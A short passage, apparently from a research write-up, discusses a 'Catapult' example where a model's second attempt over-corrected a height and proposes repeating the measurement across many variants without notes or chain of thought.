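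In the Catapult example, the second attempt changed the height by more than twice the right amount, but a single case with notes is weak evidence. Researchers could repeat the measurement without notes on many variants, using the engine to find the right correction for each. The model would have to choose the second placement without a chain of thought, since otherwise it could work out the correction in writing.
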